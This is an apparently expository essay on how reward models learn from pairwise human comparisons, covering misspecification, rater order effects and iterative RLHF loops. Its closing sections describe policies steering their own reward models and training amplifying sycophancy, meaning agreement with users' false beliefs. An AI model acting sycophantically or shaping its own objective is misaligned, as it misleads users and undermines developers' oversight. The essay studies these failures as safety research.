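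### How the choice of pairs determines the scores

The likelihood peaks at the scores for which each output's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, derive the condition for a large number of answers, which must hold for every output x:

$$\sum_{y} w_{xy}\,\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_x-r_y)}}=\sum_{y} w_{xy}\,P(x \text{ preferred to } y)$$

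Here w_xy is the share of queries that pair x with y, and r_x and r_y are the fitted scores. The left side is the wins the Bradley-Terry model predicts for x, and the right side is the wins x actually gets.

If people follow the Bradley-Terry model, its predicted win rates can match the observed ones for every pair. How heavily each pair is weighted, meaning how often it is compared, then doesn't change the scores learned, as long as the pairs link all the outputs. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) cites many proofs that maximum likelihood recovers the true scores in this case. If people don't follow the model, the predictions match only each output's weighted total of wins, and the weights determine which pairs the model gets wrong.

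Suppose that raters prefer A to B 70% of the time, B to C 70% of the time, and C to A 60% of the time. No set of scores can reproduce all three rates, because A would need a higher score than B, B a higher score than C, and C a higher score than A. Scores can reproduce any two of the rates perfectly, so a developer who asks about only two of the pairs gets one of these results:

| Pairs asked about | Fitted ranking | Share of top output after training | Prediction for the missing pair | True rate |
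|---|---|---|---|---|
| A–B and B–C | A, B, C | 82% | A beats C 84% of the time | 40% |
| A–B and C–A | C, A, B | 66% | C beats B 78% of the time | 30% |
| B–C and C–A | B, C, A | 79% | B beats A 78% of the time | 30% |

The shares assume a drift penalty β of 0.5 and a starting policy that produces each output equally often. Any of the three outputs can come first. The model fits the recorded answers exactly, so checking it against them reveals no problem.

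If raters compare all three pairs equally often, the fitted model ranks A first, but only narrowly. The fitted gaps between A and B and between B and C are both about 0.13. The model therefore predicts that A beats B 53% of the time, which is close to indifference, when the true rate is 70%.

Such a cycle can arise even if every rater is consistent. Suppose that 40% of raters rank the outputs A, B, C, another 30% rank them B, C, A, and the remaining 30% rank them C, A, B. Then the first and third groups, 70% of raters, prefer A to B. Similarly, 70% prefer B to C and 60% prefer C to A, as in the example. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) gives a version with three people in which every majority is two to one.

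In ordinary feedback training, the policy's output frequencies determine how much each comparison counts. If both outputs in a pair are drawn independently from the policy, the fitted scores rank outputs by how often they beat a random output from that policy. Suppose people usually prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and the policy produces A 80% of the time and B and C 10% each. Counting a pair of identical outputs as half a win, C wins 56% of the time, A 51% and B 36%, so C gets the highest score. If the policy mostly produced B, A would get the highest score, and if it mostly produced C, B would.

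Munos and colleagues prove that whenever the best-fitting Bradley-Terry model predicts the wrong win rate for even one pair of outputs, fitting it to some other distribution of outputs gives different scores. In the proof, they make one output in the mispredicted pair more common. This changes the other output's actual and predicted win rates by different amounts, so the old scores no longer satisfy the fitting condition.

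### When the ranking is safe

The learned ranking can depend on which queries are asked even when the preferences contain no cycle. In *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) studied identity preference optimisation, a relative of DPO that favours outputs with a high average win rate against the sampled ones. They constructed preferences that rank the outputs so that each beats every output below it at least half the time. They could move the best output to any rank except last by changing only how often each output was sampled.

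They also found that no sampling distribution can reverse the order of two outputs if preferences satisfy strong transitivity. This condition requires that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A beats C at least as often as A beats B, and at least as often as B beats C. It holds for the Bradley-Terry model and for many other models that give each output a single underlying quality. Changing the sampling can still change how strongly the trained policy favours the better outputs.

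The protection assumes that the two outputs in a pair are drawn independently from the same distribution. A selection rule can break this assumption. Suppose that the true order is A, B, C, D, and that the better output wins at these rates:

- A beats B 55% of the time.
- A beats C, B beats C and C beats D 60% of the time.
- A beats D and B beats D 90% of the time.

These rates satisfy strong transitivity. But if the rule selects only the pairs A–C, C–D and B–D, the fitted model scores A 0.81 above D and B 2.20 above D. It therefore ranks B above A and predicts that B would win 80% of their comparisons, when A would actually win slightly more than half.

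### When the fitted model is too simple

Even if people follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, the reward model may be too simple to represent their scores. Suppose short, medium and long replies have true scores of 0, 2 and 1, and the reward model multiplies length, coded as 0, 1 or 2, by a single weight. If raters compare only short and medium replies, the learned weight is +2 and training favours long replies. If they compare only medium and long replies, the weight is −1 and training favours short ones. In both cases, the reward model fails to rank medium replies first, although people like them best.

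*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives a similar example for DPO, in which the data are unlimited and follow the Bradley-Terry model, but the policy can't represent the ideal solution. Depending on how often each pair appears, DPO learns the desired behaviour, its opposite, or nothing. Asking about every pair isn't enough to prevent this, because the relative frequencies still matter. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) likewise finds that DPO and RLHF with a separate reward model can converge to very different policies, depending on the data.

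A larger network could represent the preference for medium replies, but no network that gives each output a single score could represent the cycle among A, B and C. So for developers with very large models, disagreement between raters is probably the harder problem to remove.

*Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias* (Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2022) is the most direct test of adaptive querying with a wrong model. Active learning bias is the extra error on the target distribution from learning on unrepresentative, actively chosen queries. The researchers chose each query by expected information gain, the criterion behind the Psi method.

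In the first set of simulations, y was a quadratic function of x plus random noise, and the target distribution was uniform over x from 0 to 100. The fitted models were a straight line, a quadratic and a cubic, with 100 observations per experiment and 1,000 experiments. With the quadratic and the cubic, which can both represent the true curve, adaptive querying reduced the error on new cases faster than random querying, and the two methods ended at the same level. The straight line can't represent the true curve, and with this model adaptive querying ended with a larger error than random querying.

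For example, suppose y is exactly x², x runs from 0 to 10, and a developer fits a straight line. The most informative observations are at the ends of the range, because they determine the line's slope most precisely. The line through the two ends predicts 50 at the midpoint, where the true value is 25. The best line for the whole range predicts about 33 there. Over the whole range, the line through the ends has six times the average squared error of the best line. More observations at the ends would only make the developer more certain of the worse line.

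With these models, the best next observation doesn't depend on the answers so far, so an experimenter could have chosen all the observations in advance. The harm therefore came from where the observations lay, not from feedback between answers and questions. Fresh answers to the same questions would not remove it, although simulated fresh answers did remove the winner's curse in conjoint analysis.

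### People who follow a different theory

Sloman and colleagues then simulated people choosing whether to accept gambles. Each of 200 randomly generated gambles offered some chance of winning one amount and otherwise a loss of another, and the alternative was no change. The fitted model was a simple form of expected utility theory, in which a gamble that wins G with probability p and otherwise loses L has the value

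$$V = p\,G^{\alpha} - (1-p)\,L^{\alpha}$$

The chance of accepting is a logistic function of V. The only unknown is α, which describes how quickly extra money loses its appeal. When the simulated people followed this theory, adaptive and random querying both came close to the best possible predictions, but adaptive querying got there sooner.

In another version, people followed prospect theory, which describes real choices better. It distorts the probabilities and gives losses extra weight. For a gamble with equal chances of winning or losing $10, the fitted model predicts 50% acceptance for any value of α, but someone who weighs losses 1.5 times as heavily as gains might accept only about a third of the time.

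Across 1,000 simulated experiments of 100 questions each, adaptive querying now ended with worse predictions for the 200 gambles than random querying did. The harm was generally larger when the fitted model was further from the truth, though less consistently than in the simulations with curves.

These simulations resemble reward learning in that a person chooses between two options and a computer infers what they value. But their model had one unknown parameter, whereas a reward model can have billions and may be able to represent loss aversion. The results show that the same querying rule can help or hurt depending on the model, but a developer can't use them to estimate how large the harm would be in a language model.

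The harm shrank when the fitted model assumed that people's answers were noisier than they were. In the straight-line simulations, assuming ten times the true standard deviation removed almost all the difference between adaptive and random querying. The assumption also changed which observations the system selected, but the improvement was nearly the same when the researchers kept the original selection. The improvement therefore came mainly from the model's less confident predictions. In a simulation with yes-or-no answers, assuming more noise reduced the harm but did not eliminate it.

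Sloman and colleagues measured error by how much probability the model gave to people's answers. Less confident predictions were penalized less when they were wrong, so the error could fall without any improvement in the fitted line. This limits what a developer can take from the result, because policy training normally uses a reward model's scores without accounting for their uncertainty.

### Assuming the wrong slope

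Perception researchers face the same problem when they fix the slope of the psychometric function in advance to save trials. Suppose an observer has a threshold of 10 and a slope of 0.5, and all the stimuli have a strength of 12. The observer sees 73% of them. An experimenter who assumes a slope of 1 will estimate the threshold as 11, and one who assumes 0.25 will estimate it as 8. More trials at 12 will not correct either estimate.

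If the stimuli have a strength of 10, the observer sees them half the time, and the estimate is 10 whatever slope the experimenter assumes. Concentrated queries can therefore protect the estimate from errors in the model if they lie exactly where the estimate has to be right.

Real tests don't start at the threshold, however, and those that begin with poor guesses carry some of the error forward. *Efficient estimation of stereo thresholds* measured the depth perception of 260 people and found that slopes varied widely. It then simulated 30-trial adaptive tests with different assumed slopes. Assuming too steep a slope biased the threshold estimate more than assuming too shallow a slope, although a much too shallow slope also caused errors. Tests of 100 trials gave very similar results.

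The asymmetry may arise because assuming a steep curve makes each answer count as strong evidence, so one careless early response can move the estimate too far. The researchers recommend assuming a curve shallower than most people's. In their comparisons, this cautious choice generally gave more accurate thresholds than adaptive methods that also tried to allow for an unknown slope.

Assuming a shallow slope is the same as assuming noisy answers, so this recommendation agrees with the results of Sloman and colleagues. The recommendation doesn't directly apply to a Bradley-Terry reward model. Stimulus strength has a fixed unit, but reward scores don't, so fitting the model can offset the assumed noise by scaling up the scores. The predictions would stay the same, but the larger scores would have the same effect as lowering the drift penalty.

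### How much value can a wrong model lose?

Gölz and colleagues measure the damage by how much users value the outputs they get. Each user assigns every output a value between 0 and 1 and chooses according to a personal Bradley-Terry model, which uses these values as scores and multiplies the gap between them by a factor k. The larger k is, the more reliably choices follow values. Each user therefore fits the Bradley-Terry model, but a population with different values generally doesn't, so a single set of scores is misspecified for the group.

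Distortion here is the highest average value any policy could achieve, divided by the average value the trained policy achieves. A distortion of 2 means users get, on average, half the value they could have had. If the developer limits how far the policy may drift, the comparison includes only policies within that limit. The bounds are for the worst possible population and assume unlimited data.

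Some loss is unavoidable if each user answers only one question. If k = 4.6, a user chooses an output worth 0 over one worth 1 only 1% of the time. Suppose that 18.7% of users value A at 1 and B at 0, while the rest value A at 0 and B at 0.1. The minority's strong preference and the majority's weak one balance, so A and B each win half their comparisons. Yet A's average value is about 2.3 times B's. The comparisons can't reveal this, because a user who cares ten times as much is not ten times as likely to choose the better output.

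In general, with one answer per user, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{k}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-k}}{1-e^{-k}}$$

which is about 2.34 for k = 4.6. Standard preference training, meaning RLHF or DPO, has a worse guarantee. If each output in a pair is drawn independently and the policy may drift freely, its worst-case distortion is above this limit but no higher than the limit squared, which is about 5.5 here. For large k, it is at least about k, or twice the unavoidable loss.

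If drift is limited, the worst case grows exponentially with k, again because the queries don't match the target. Suppose 96% of users value C at 1, A at 0.22 and B at 0, while the other 4% value only B, at 1. Nearly all queries involve C. Against C, B wins 4.9% of the time and A wins 4.6%, so B scores slightly higher than A.

Now suppose the starting policy almost never produces C, and the drift limit keeps C rare. Training then has to choose between A and B, and it chooses B, even though A's average value is about five times B's and A would win 70% of direct comparisons. The developer gets the wrong answer because the data contain few comparisons between A and B, the only comparison that matters for the final policy.

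### Why correlated pairs can be worse

The loss from standard training has no upper limit if the two outputs in a pair are correlated, meaning that one output affects which other output is likely to appear with it. Gölz and colleagues prove this with a chain of outputs. The population has three equally large groups, which all value the first output at one third. Each later output is worth 0 to the group that valued the previous output most. The other two groups each value it more than the previous output, by a little less than half of what that group lost.

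For k = 4.6, the chain begins like this:

| Output | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Average value | Wins against the previous output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.333 | – |
| 2 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.326 | 51% |
| 3 | 0.22 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.308 | 52% |
| 4 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.270 | 54% |

Each new output wins a narrow majority against the one before it because two of the three groups prefer it, but the average value falls. If nearly all queries compare neighbours in the chain, the fitted scores rise from one output to the next, and training selects the last one. Comparing output 4 directly with output 1 would have exposed the mistake, since output 4 wins only 44% of the time. As the chain gets longer, the average value approaches zero.

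Independent draws prevent this failure because they compare every output with the same mix of rivals. A selection rule instead produces correlated pairs. For example, a rule for finding near-ties tends to pair outputs with similar estimated scores and leave out comparisons between outputs whose scores are far apart. Gölz and colleagues raise a similar concern about Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of language models based on users' choices between two anonymous replies. Chatbot Arena shows new and highly ranked models more often. They prove that some correlated distributions could make such a ranking very misleading, but they did not find that this had happened.

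### Learning from pairs without scores

Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and colleagues introduced, fits a preference model that takes two outputs and predicts how often people will prefer one to the other, rather than giving each output a single score. It then searches for a policy that no other policy beats on average. This is a Nash equilibrium of a game in which two players each submit a policy. If both submit this one, neither can gain by switching to another.

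For the cycle among A, B and C, the solution is to produce A 40% of the time, B 20% and C 40%. This mix wins exactly half of its comparisons with each output. If there are enough answers about every pair, the solution depends on the three true rates and not on how often the developer asked about each pair.

Munos and colleagues acknowledge that the result is independent of the queries only in the ideal case. With limited data or an imperfect network, the preference model will predict common pairs better than rare ones, so the queries still affect the result. If nobody compares C with A, the model has to estimate how often people prefer one to the other from their answers about other pairs.

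Gölz and colleagues prove that Nash learning achieves the best possible distortion guarantee, 2.34 in the example. This holds for any drift limit and any way of drawing pairs that gives every pair some chance of appearing. The proof relies on the learned policy winning at least half the time against every other permitted policy, including the one with the highest average value. Because stronger preferences still make a choice somewhat more likely, a policy that wins that often can't have an average value arbitrarily far below the highest.

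Evidence from language models is much thinner. In an experiment on summarising text, a large language model judge preferred summaries from the best version of Nash learning to those from RLHF about 60% of the time. Munos and colleagues caution that the comparison wasn't fair, since the methods relied on different learned models, and say they weren't trying to show that either was superior.

With this approach, policy-dependent queries can even reduce the number of comparisons needed. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends the guarantee to policies that treat overlapping groups of users differently. In one version, each query pairs an output from the current policy with a random alternative. For m possible outputs, the number of comparisons the guarantee requires then grows in proportion to m−1, instead of m(m−1)/2 with random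 pairs. For ten outputs, the factor is 9 instead of 45. The limit on distortion is the same for both.

### What worst-case bounds say about practice

The upper bound for Nash learning covers every population that satisfies the assumptions, so a developer could rely on it if the assumptions held and there were enough data. But the bound is weak, because users can still lose more than half of the achievable value at a distortion of 2.34. The lower bounds for RLHF show only that some populations and query distributions lead to large losses, not that real ones do.

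The worst cases require unusual populations. In the chain, three groups have to trade places in a precise pattern, and nearly all queries have to compare neighbouring outputs. The average value also falls slowly along the chain. By a rough calculation with k = 4.6, the chain needs about 250 outputs before the last is worth a tenth of the first.

Real distortion can be much smaller than the bounds allow. Brodkey and colleagues used people's ratings of four coffees to simulate one comparison per person, and checked the results against ratings they had held back. In the group that fared worst, the average distortion was 1.28 with ordinary Nash learning and 1.08 with their group-based method. But choosing among four coffees is a far easier problem than choosing among all possible replies to a prompt, and these figures don't measure distortion under standard RLHF.

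The theory also leaves out much of what happens in a reward model. Gölz and colleagues analyse one prompt at a time and assume that the system can assign any score to any output. A real network uses answers about some prompts to score replies to others, which could correct the errors or spread them. Their exponential bound for RLHF requires queries that differ greatly from what the starting policy produces. Developers often draw both outputs from a policy close to the starting one, and Gölz and colleagues leave open how large the distortion can get in that case when drift is limited.

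## Do earlier questions change how people answer later ones?

The usual way to fit a reward model assumes that a person's answer depends only on the pair in front of them. In experiments, answers also depend a little on what the person has just seen and said, which perception researchers call a sequential dependency. This mostly adds noise when the questions come in random order, but it can cause a lasting error when the procedure is adaptive, because the last answer then influences both the next question and the person's reply to it.

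### Perception experiments

In a typical experiment, an observer sees a tilted grating, turns a bar to the same angle, and then does the same for a new grating. The bar usually ends up slightly too close to the angle of the previous grating. Fischer and Whitney described this pull, known as serial dependence, in 2014. *Serial dependence in visual perception*, a meta-analysis by Manassi, Murai and Whitney (2023), found it in 19 of the 22 studies that measured it in degrees. In the median study, the pull peaked at about 2.2 degrees. It acts mainly between similar stimuli and fades over three to five trials, or about 12 to 20 seconds.

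People's ratings of faces also tend to shift toward the previous face, but this effect is least consistent for attractiveness, the face judgment closest to a preference. Some of the eight attractiveness studies found a shift toward the previous face and others found a shift away from it, and the combined effect was only modestly significant (p = 0.022). The meta-analysis may also overstate how common serial dependence is, because it included only papers framed as studies of the effect, and many of them had few observers.

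*Laws of concatenated perception* describes two opposing effects, which may partly explain the mixed results. The visual system adapts to what it has just seen, which makes a new stimulus look less like the last one, but earlier decisions make later ones more similar to them.

Choosing between two options is more like answering a preference query than turning a bar is. Fründ, Wichmann and Macke (2014), in *Quantifying the effect of intertrial dependence on perceptual decisions*, analysed 187,051 two-way choices by 22 observers in four experiments, with tasks such as spotting a brighter patch or hearing a tone in noise. Their model let the last seven stimuli and answers shift the usual psychometric function left or right. These earlier trials significantly affected the choices of 19 of the 22 observers.

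On hard trials, where observers were right 55% to 75% of the time, history accounted for an average of 13.7% of the variation that the model could explain, and for 48.2% in one observer. On easy trials it accounted for 1.4%. These figures overstate the effect because they leave out the randomness in people's answers. On hard trials, the model predicted 56.5% of answers from the history alone, compared with 50% for guessing. It predicted 64.8% from the stimulus alone and 65.5% from both. *The Role of Response Bias in Perceptual Learning* likewise found a common but small effect in untrained observers. The previous answer helped predict the next one for 19 of 30 people, but explained only 3.3% of the variability in their responses.

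The direction of the effect depended on the task. In the brightness experiment that Fründ and colleagues analysed, observers tended to switch answers from one trial to the next, while those listening for a tone tended to repeat their previous answer. In two experiments, many observers switched mainly after a mistake, probably because they got feedback after each trial.

Removing the influence of history lowered the measured thresholds by only 3% on average. Because the trials came in random order, history shifted the curve left about as often as right, so the average curve had nearly the same midpoint and was only slightly flatter. The researchers warn that the effects could be larger with adaptive procedures.

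An observer's sensitivity can also drift over days. If someone's threshold is 9 on Monday and 11 on Tuesday, a curve fitted to both days' data will be flatter than the curve for either day. Wallis, Baker and colleagues (2013), in *The slope of the psychometric function and non-stationarity of thresholds*, looked for this in two members of their team, who each completed more than 25,000 trials. The average slope was 2.78 when they pooled the sessions and 3.16 when they fitted each session separately.

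Drift explains little of that gap. Thresholds varied by only about 0.8 decibels between sessions, and the researchers concluded that the separate fits were too steep because each had too few trials. But both observers were highly practised, and a new rater who is still working out what counts as a good reply could drift much further.

### Labelling text

Sequential dependencies also appear when people label text for pay. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017), in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, tested whether a worker's last label helped predict the next one after accounting for expert judgments or, for translations, the average of many workers' ratings. They found both positive and negative associations between consecutive labels.

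When workers had to say which of two events happened first, they tended to alternate between the two answers. Among reasonably accurate workers, the odds of a given answer were about 43% lower if the worker had just given the same answer than if they had just given the other one. When the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, the odds were about 16% lower. Workers may have expected the two answers to come up equally often even over short runs, like gamblers who expect red after a run of black.

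In ratings of translation quality, scores instead moved toward the previous score. A one-point increase in the previous score raised the next by 0.03 points for reliable workers and by 0.19 points for workers whose ratings had failed the quality checks. Among reliable workers, the effect shrank by about two-thirds from the first third of a 100-sentence task to the last, perhaps because they got used to the scale. Reliable workers showed no significant effect when rating the emotions in news headlines.

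A translation scored 0.18 standard deviations lower after a poor translation than after a good one. The difference was still 0.12 when the scores of 15 workers were averaged, because all 15 had seen the translations in the same order. Mathur and colleagues recommend giving each worker a separate random order, so that the errors differ between workers and average out.

Answers can also change over the course of a session. *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2024) analysed the labels that 908 people gave to tweets in batches of 50. People were 2.8 percentage points less likely to call the last tweet in a batch hateful than the first, and 4.5 points less likely to call it offensive. Tiredness or boredom is a plausible cause, but the experiment could not establish the cause. Each tweet also appeared in the same position for everyone who labelled it, so the more hateful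 tweets may have come earlier by chance.

An answer can depend more on the preceding question than on its position in the batch. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) describes an earlier experiment in which people labeled 46.6% of tweets as hate speech when asked about hate speech first, but 39.3% when they had just answered a question about offensive language.

### Why adaptive order matters

A small extension of the psychometric function shows what memory does to a staircase. The log-odds of an event with probability p are ln(p/(1−p)), which is zero at 50%. On a logistic curve with slope b and threshold m, the log-odds of a "yes" to a stimulus of strength x are b(x−m). Now let a stand for the previous answer, +1 for "yes" and −1 for "no", and let h be the strength of the person's tendency to repeat it:

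$$\text{log-odds}_t = b(x_t-m)+h\,a_{t-1}$$

With h = 0.4, a person looking at a stimulus exactly at the threshold says "yes" 60% of the time after answering "yes" and 40% of the time after answering "no". A negative h describes someone who tends to switch answers.

In a staircase with steps of size d, the new level is x_{t−1} − d·a_{t−1}. Substituting this gives

$$\text{log-odds}_t = b(x_{t-1}-m)+(h-bd)\,a_{t-1}$$

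If the person tends to repeat answers, the previous answer now has two opposing effects. With a slope of 1, a step of 0.5 and h = 0.4, the weaker stimulus after a "yes" lowers the log-odds of another "yes" by 0.5, but memory raises them by 0.4, so they fall by only 0.1. An experimenter who looked only at these changes and didn't know about the memory effect would estimate a slope of 0.2 instead of 1.

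Fitting a curve to the whole record gives a better estimate, because it also compares levels that are many steps apart, but the result is still wrong. Over a long staircase the levels neither spread out nor close in, so the steps must on average leave the squared distance from the threshold unchanged. This is possible only if the stimulus is, on average, half a step above the threshold when the person says "yes". It is then half a step below the threshold on the next trial. After a "no" the reverse holds. A tendency to repeat therefore adds "yes" answers mostly when the stimulus is weak and "no" answers mostly when it is strong, which flattens the fitted curve. For small steps, the fitted slope approaches

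$$\frac{2b}{1+e^{h}}$$

In random order, the previous answer has no connection with the strength of the next stimulus. Memory then flattens the curve slightly, whichever way it works:

| Tendency | Slope from a long staircase | Slope from random order |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat (h = 0.4) | 20% too shallow | 4% too shallow |
| Switch (h = −0.4) | 20% too steep | 4% too shallow |

More trials will not remove these errors, because the fitted model leaves out something that affects people's answers. Staircases make the fitted curve too steep even when earlier trials don't affect later answers, but with a constant step size this bias fades as the test gets longer. A tendency to repeat answers counteracts the bias, and a tendency to switch adds to it. Experimenters can't count on the two errors cancelling, because observers differ in the direction and strength of their tendency.

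### Short-term memory in feedback training

How far these results apply to feedback training depends partly on how quickly the system adapts its questions to earlier answers. In perception experiments, the effect of earlier trials on later answers fades within seconds or a few trials, while Meta collected comparisons for Llama 2 in weekly batches. If a developer also assigns each pair to a random rater, a rater's last answer has almost no influence on the next pair they see. It has much more influence when a conversation continues from the reply the rater chose, or when a system interviews one user and picks each question based on the previous answer.

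The effect also depends on what a rater tends to repeat. If a rater keeps choosing the reply on the left, a developer can prevent a lasting bias by placing the replies at random, but this doesn't help if the rater keeps choosing the longer reply. Suppose a system is measuring how much accuracy a rater would give up for a longer reply. It makes the next long reply less accurate each time the rater picks the longer one, and more accurate each time they pick the shorter one. This is a staircase, so a tendency to repeat choices would make the rater look less sensitive to accuracy than they are. The estimated reward differences would be too small, which is the opposite of the exaggeration that adaptive pairing produced in essay scores. No experiment seems to have tested this with language models.

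A rater's last answer has the most influence when the selection rule looks for near-ties. If two replies are equally good and h = 0.4, a rater picks reply A between 40% and 60% of the time, depending on their last answer. If A would normally win 95% of the time, the range is only 93% to 97%. Long runs of close comparisons could also tire raters more than a mixture of easy and hard ones. Beck and colleagues suggest testing whether order effects grow with difficulty, and note that in active learning the model's needs often determine the order.

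### When the whole context shifts

Other influences can last longer than a few trials, and these could matter even if the questions adapt slowly. When one policy writes all the outputs, raters may see hundreds of replies with the same habits, which might shift their later ratings. *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) reports a small example of such a shift. One annotator noticed that after several highly subjective texts in a row, they tended to rate the next ones as less subjective than they would have after more objective texts. This is one person's impression, but if many raters reacted to the same policy in the same way, averaging their answers would not remove the shift.

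Asking raters to compare two replies offers some protection against the effects of earlier questions. If a rater becomes stricter about everything, both replies lose the same amount, so the gap between them doesn't change. But a rater who has grown tired of flattery will mark down only the more flattering reply.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, describe such changes with a Bradley-Terry model in which the score of a reply depends on the rater's state s, which includes mood and attention. The reward model then learns from an average over states:

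$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B)=\sum_s P(s)\,\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A(s)-r_B(s))}}$$

For example, suppose a rested rater finds two replies equally good, while a stressed rater scores the more soothing one higher by 1 and so picks it 73% of the time. If 30% of the answers come from stressed raters, the soothing reply wins 57% of comparisons, and its fitted score is 0.28 higher than the other's. Collecting more answers under the same conditions won't remove this gap. If raters' states instead varied independently around the rested one, without shifting their preferences on average, the effect would mostly average out.

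Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present this effect as a hypothesis, with a plan for testing it, and nobody has measured its size. Most of the public evidence about strain on annotators comes from content moderation, where people read disturbing material. There is less direct evidence about people who rank replies. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk think the strain could carry over if the same workers do both jobs. Datasets usually don't record what a rater saw earlier or how long they had been working, so outsiders can't check for the effect.

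### Training and wording

Raters also see a developer's instructions before they answer a question, and these can change their answers without changing what they want. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) showed this with a simple game in which a vehicle makes deliveries on a grid. Participants first learned how many points each event was worth, so the researchers knew the true objective. The participants then compared pairs of short routes.

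Many algorithms assume that people prefer the route that earns more points within the clip. People may instead prefer the route that shows better decisions, even if the points would come later. In an experiment with ten people in each group, teaching participants either rule significantly shifted their choices toward it.

Changing only the question had a smaller effect. Asking which path had "better immediate outcomes", instead of which one people preferred, shifted answers slightly but significantly toward the points rule. Asking which path reflected better decision-making had no significant effect. In a version of the game with chance events, another question was meant to encourage a third rule, based on how good a position the vehicle ended up in. It instead shifted answers significantly toward the decision rule.

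Training people in a decision rule did not always change their answers or improve the objective learned from them. When participants learned the rule in one game and then judged routes in another, the training did not significantly change their answers. The researchers suspect that learning both the rule and a new game had tired them. After training in the points rule, people's choices fitted that rule better than the control group's did, but the reward functions learned from the trained group's choices produced good behaviour less often.

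These were small experiments on grid games, and the researchers influenced people openly, through explicit teaching and new questions. The results show that people can give different answers under the same objective, which a training system might in principle exploit. They don't show how strongly ordinary comparisons influence people's answers to later ones.

### Answers without settled preferences

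Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people have no settled preference on some questions. They cite a 1964 study that asked the same people the same political questions at different times and found that, on several issues, many answers were close to random. People may also form a preference on the spot, based on whatever considerations are on their minds. Ghafouri and colleagues expect such answers mainly on questions about values, such as whether a reply is harmful or politically neutral, and less often when one reply is clearly better. If they are right, the order of questions should matter most for value judgments, because earlier questions affect what people have on their minds.

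One study of two sets of human judgments of AI systems found that inconsistent answers skewed in particular directions instead of cancelling out. Leaving out the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale.

These changes are large, but they don't show that earlier questions caused the inconsistency. The excluded annotators may also have held different views from the rest, so leaving them out may have removed real opinions along with noise. To isolate the effect of order, a developer would have to show the same pair to similar raters after different sequences of questions. No published study seems to have done this with preferences between language model outputs.

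## Can the system steer its own objective through the questions it produces?

When a developer repeats the training cycle, each round's answers help determine the next round's questions. The policy generates the outputs that raters compare, their choices shape the reward model, and the reward model shapes the next policy. An error can therefore affect the data meant to correct it, even if nothing in the system resembles an intention. Whether a system could also gain by steering its questions depends on how it learns from the answers and what its training rewards.

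### How the loop can reinforce errors

Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, describe the loop with two sets of parameters, θ for the policy and φ for the reward model. The developer fits φ to answers about the current policy's outputs, so the best-fitting value φ* depends on θ. A small change to the policy then affects its expected score J in two ways:

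$$\frac{dJ}{d\theta}=\frac{\partial J}{\partial\theta}+\frac{\partial J}{\partial\phi}\,\frac{d\phi^*}{d\theta}$$

The term ∂J/∂θ is the gain under the present reward model. The product after it is the gain from changing the reward model the developer fits next, which the researchers call parameter steering. Standard training algorithms compute only ∂J/∂θ, because they treat the reward model as fixed. They don't push the policy toward outputs that would make the next reward model give higher rewards, but the policy's outputs still change that model.

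In a simulation, this was enough to misdirect training. The best output was a point in a ten-dimensional space, and the researchers repeatedly refit the reward model, a small neural network, to the 50 most recent samples. Under standard training, the policy first moved toward the best output and then drifted away. Drift was most likely when the reward model was too simple to represent the true scores, and using a larger model could improve the result substantially.

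The earlier example of a reward model that multiplies length by a single weight shows one way this could happen. Early comparisons between short and medium replies would make the policy's replies longer. Once most comparisons were between medium and long replies, a reward model fitted to people's latest answers would make the policy's replies shorter again, and the policy would never settle on the medium replies that people like best.

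The loop can also reinforce a trait that happens to accompany quality. Suppose a policy's careful replies usually contain bulleted lists and its careless ones don't. Raters choose the careful replies, but their choices don't record why. The reward model may therefore partly reward the lists, and training then produces more of them. Comparisons that included careful replies without lists, or careless replies with them, would show that raters don't care about lists, but the policy rarely writes either kind. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, found in experiments that RLHF can amplify an unwanted bias that accompanies quality, even when raters have no preference for the bias itself.

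### Pairs in which only one output has the trait

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out which comparisons teach a reward model to favour a trait, using the example of sycophancy, which here means agreeing with a user's false belief. A rater's choice gives information about how agreement compares with correction only in mixed pairs, where one reply agrees with the user and the other corrects the mistake.

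Let P be the chance that raters prefer the agreeing reply in a mixed pair. If a Bradley-Terry model can match raters' choices exactly, the average score gap between agreeing and correcting replies is

$$B=\text{average over mixed pairs of }\ln\frac{P}{1-P}$$

Agreement scores higher on average if B is positive, but B can be negative even when agreeing replies win most mixed comparisons. Suppose agreeing replies beat nine out of ten corrections 60% of the time, but beat the tenth, a much better correction, only 1% of the time. Agreeing replies then win 54% of mixed comparisons, yet B is about −0.09, so light training against this reward model would make the policy slightly less sycophantic. Under heavier training, the few replies with the highest scores matter more than the averages.

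When B is positive, repeated training can compound the effect. Suppose raters pick the agreeing reply in 62% of mixed pairs, which corresponds to a gap of 0.5, β is 0.5, and replies differ in no other way. One round of training multiplies the odds of agreement by e, or about 2.7, so a policy that agreed with 20% of false beliefs will then agree with 40%. If each later round starts from the latest policy and measures drift from it, the share rises to 65% after the second round and 83% after the third. The share stays at 40% if every round starts from the original policy instead.

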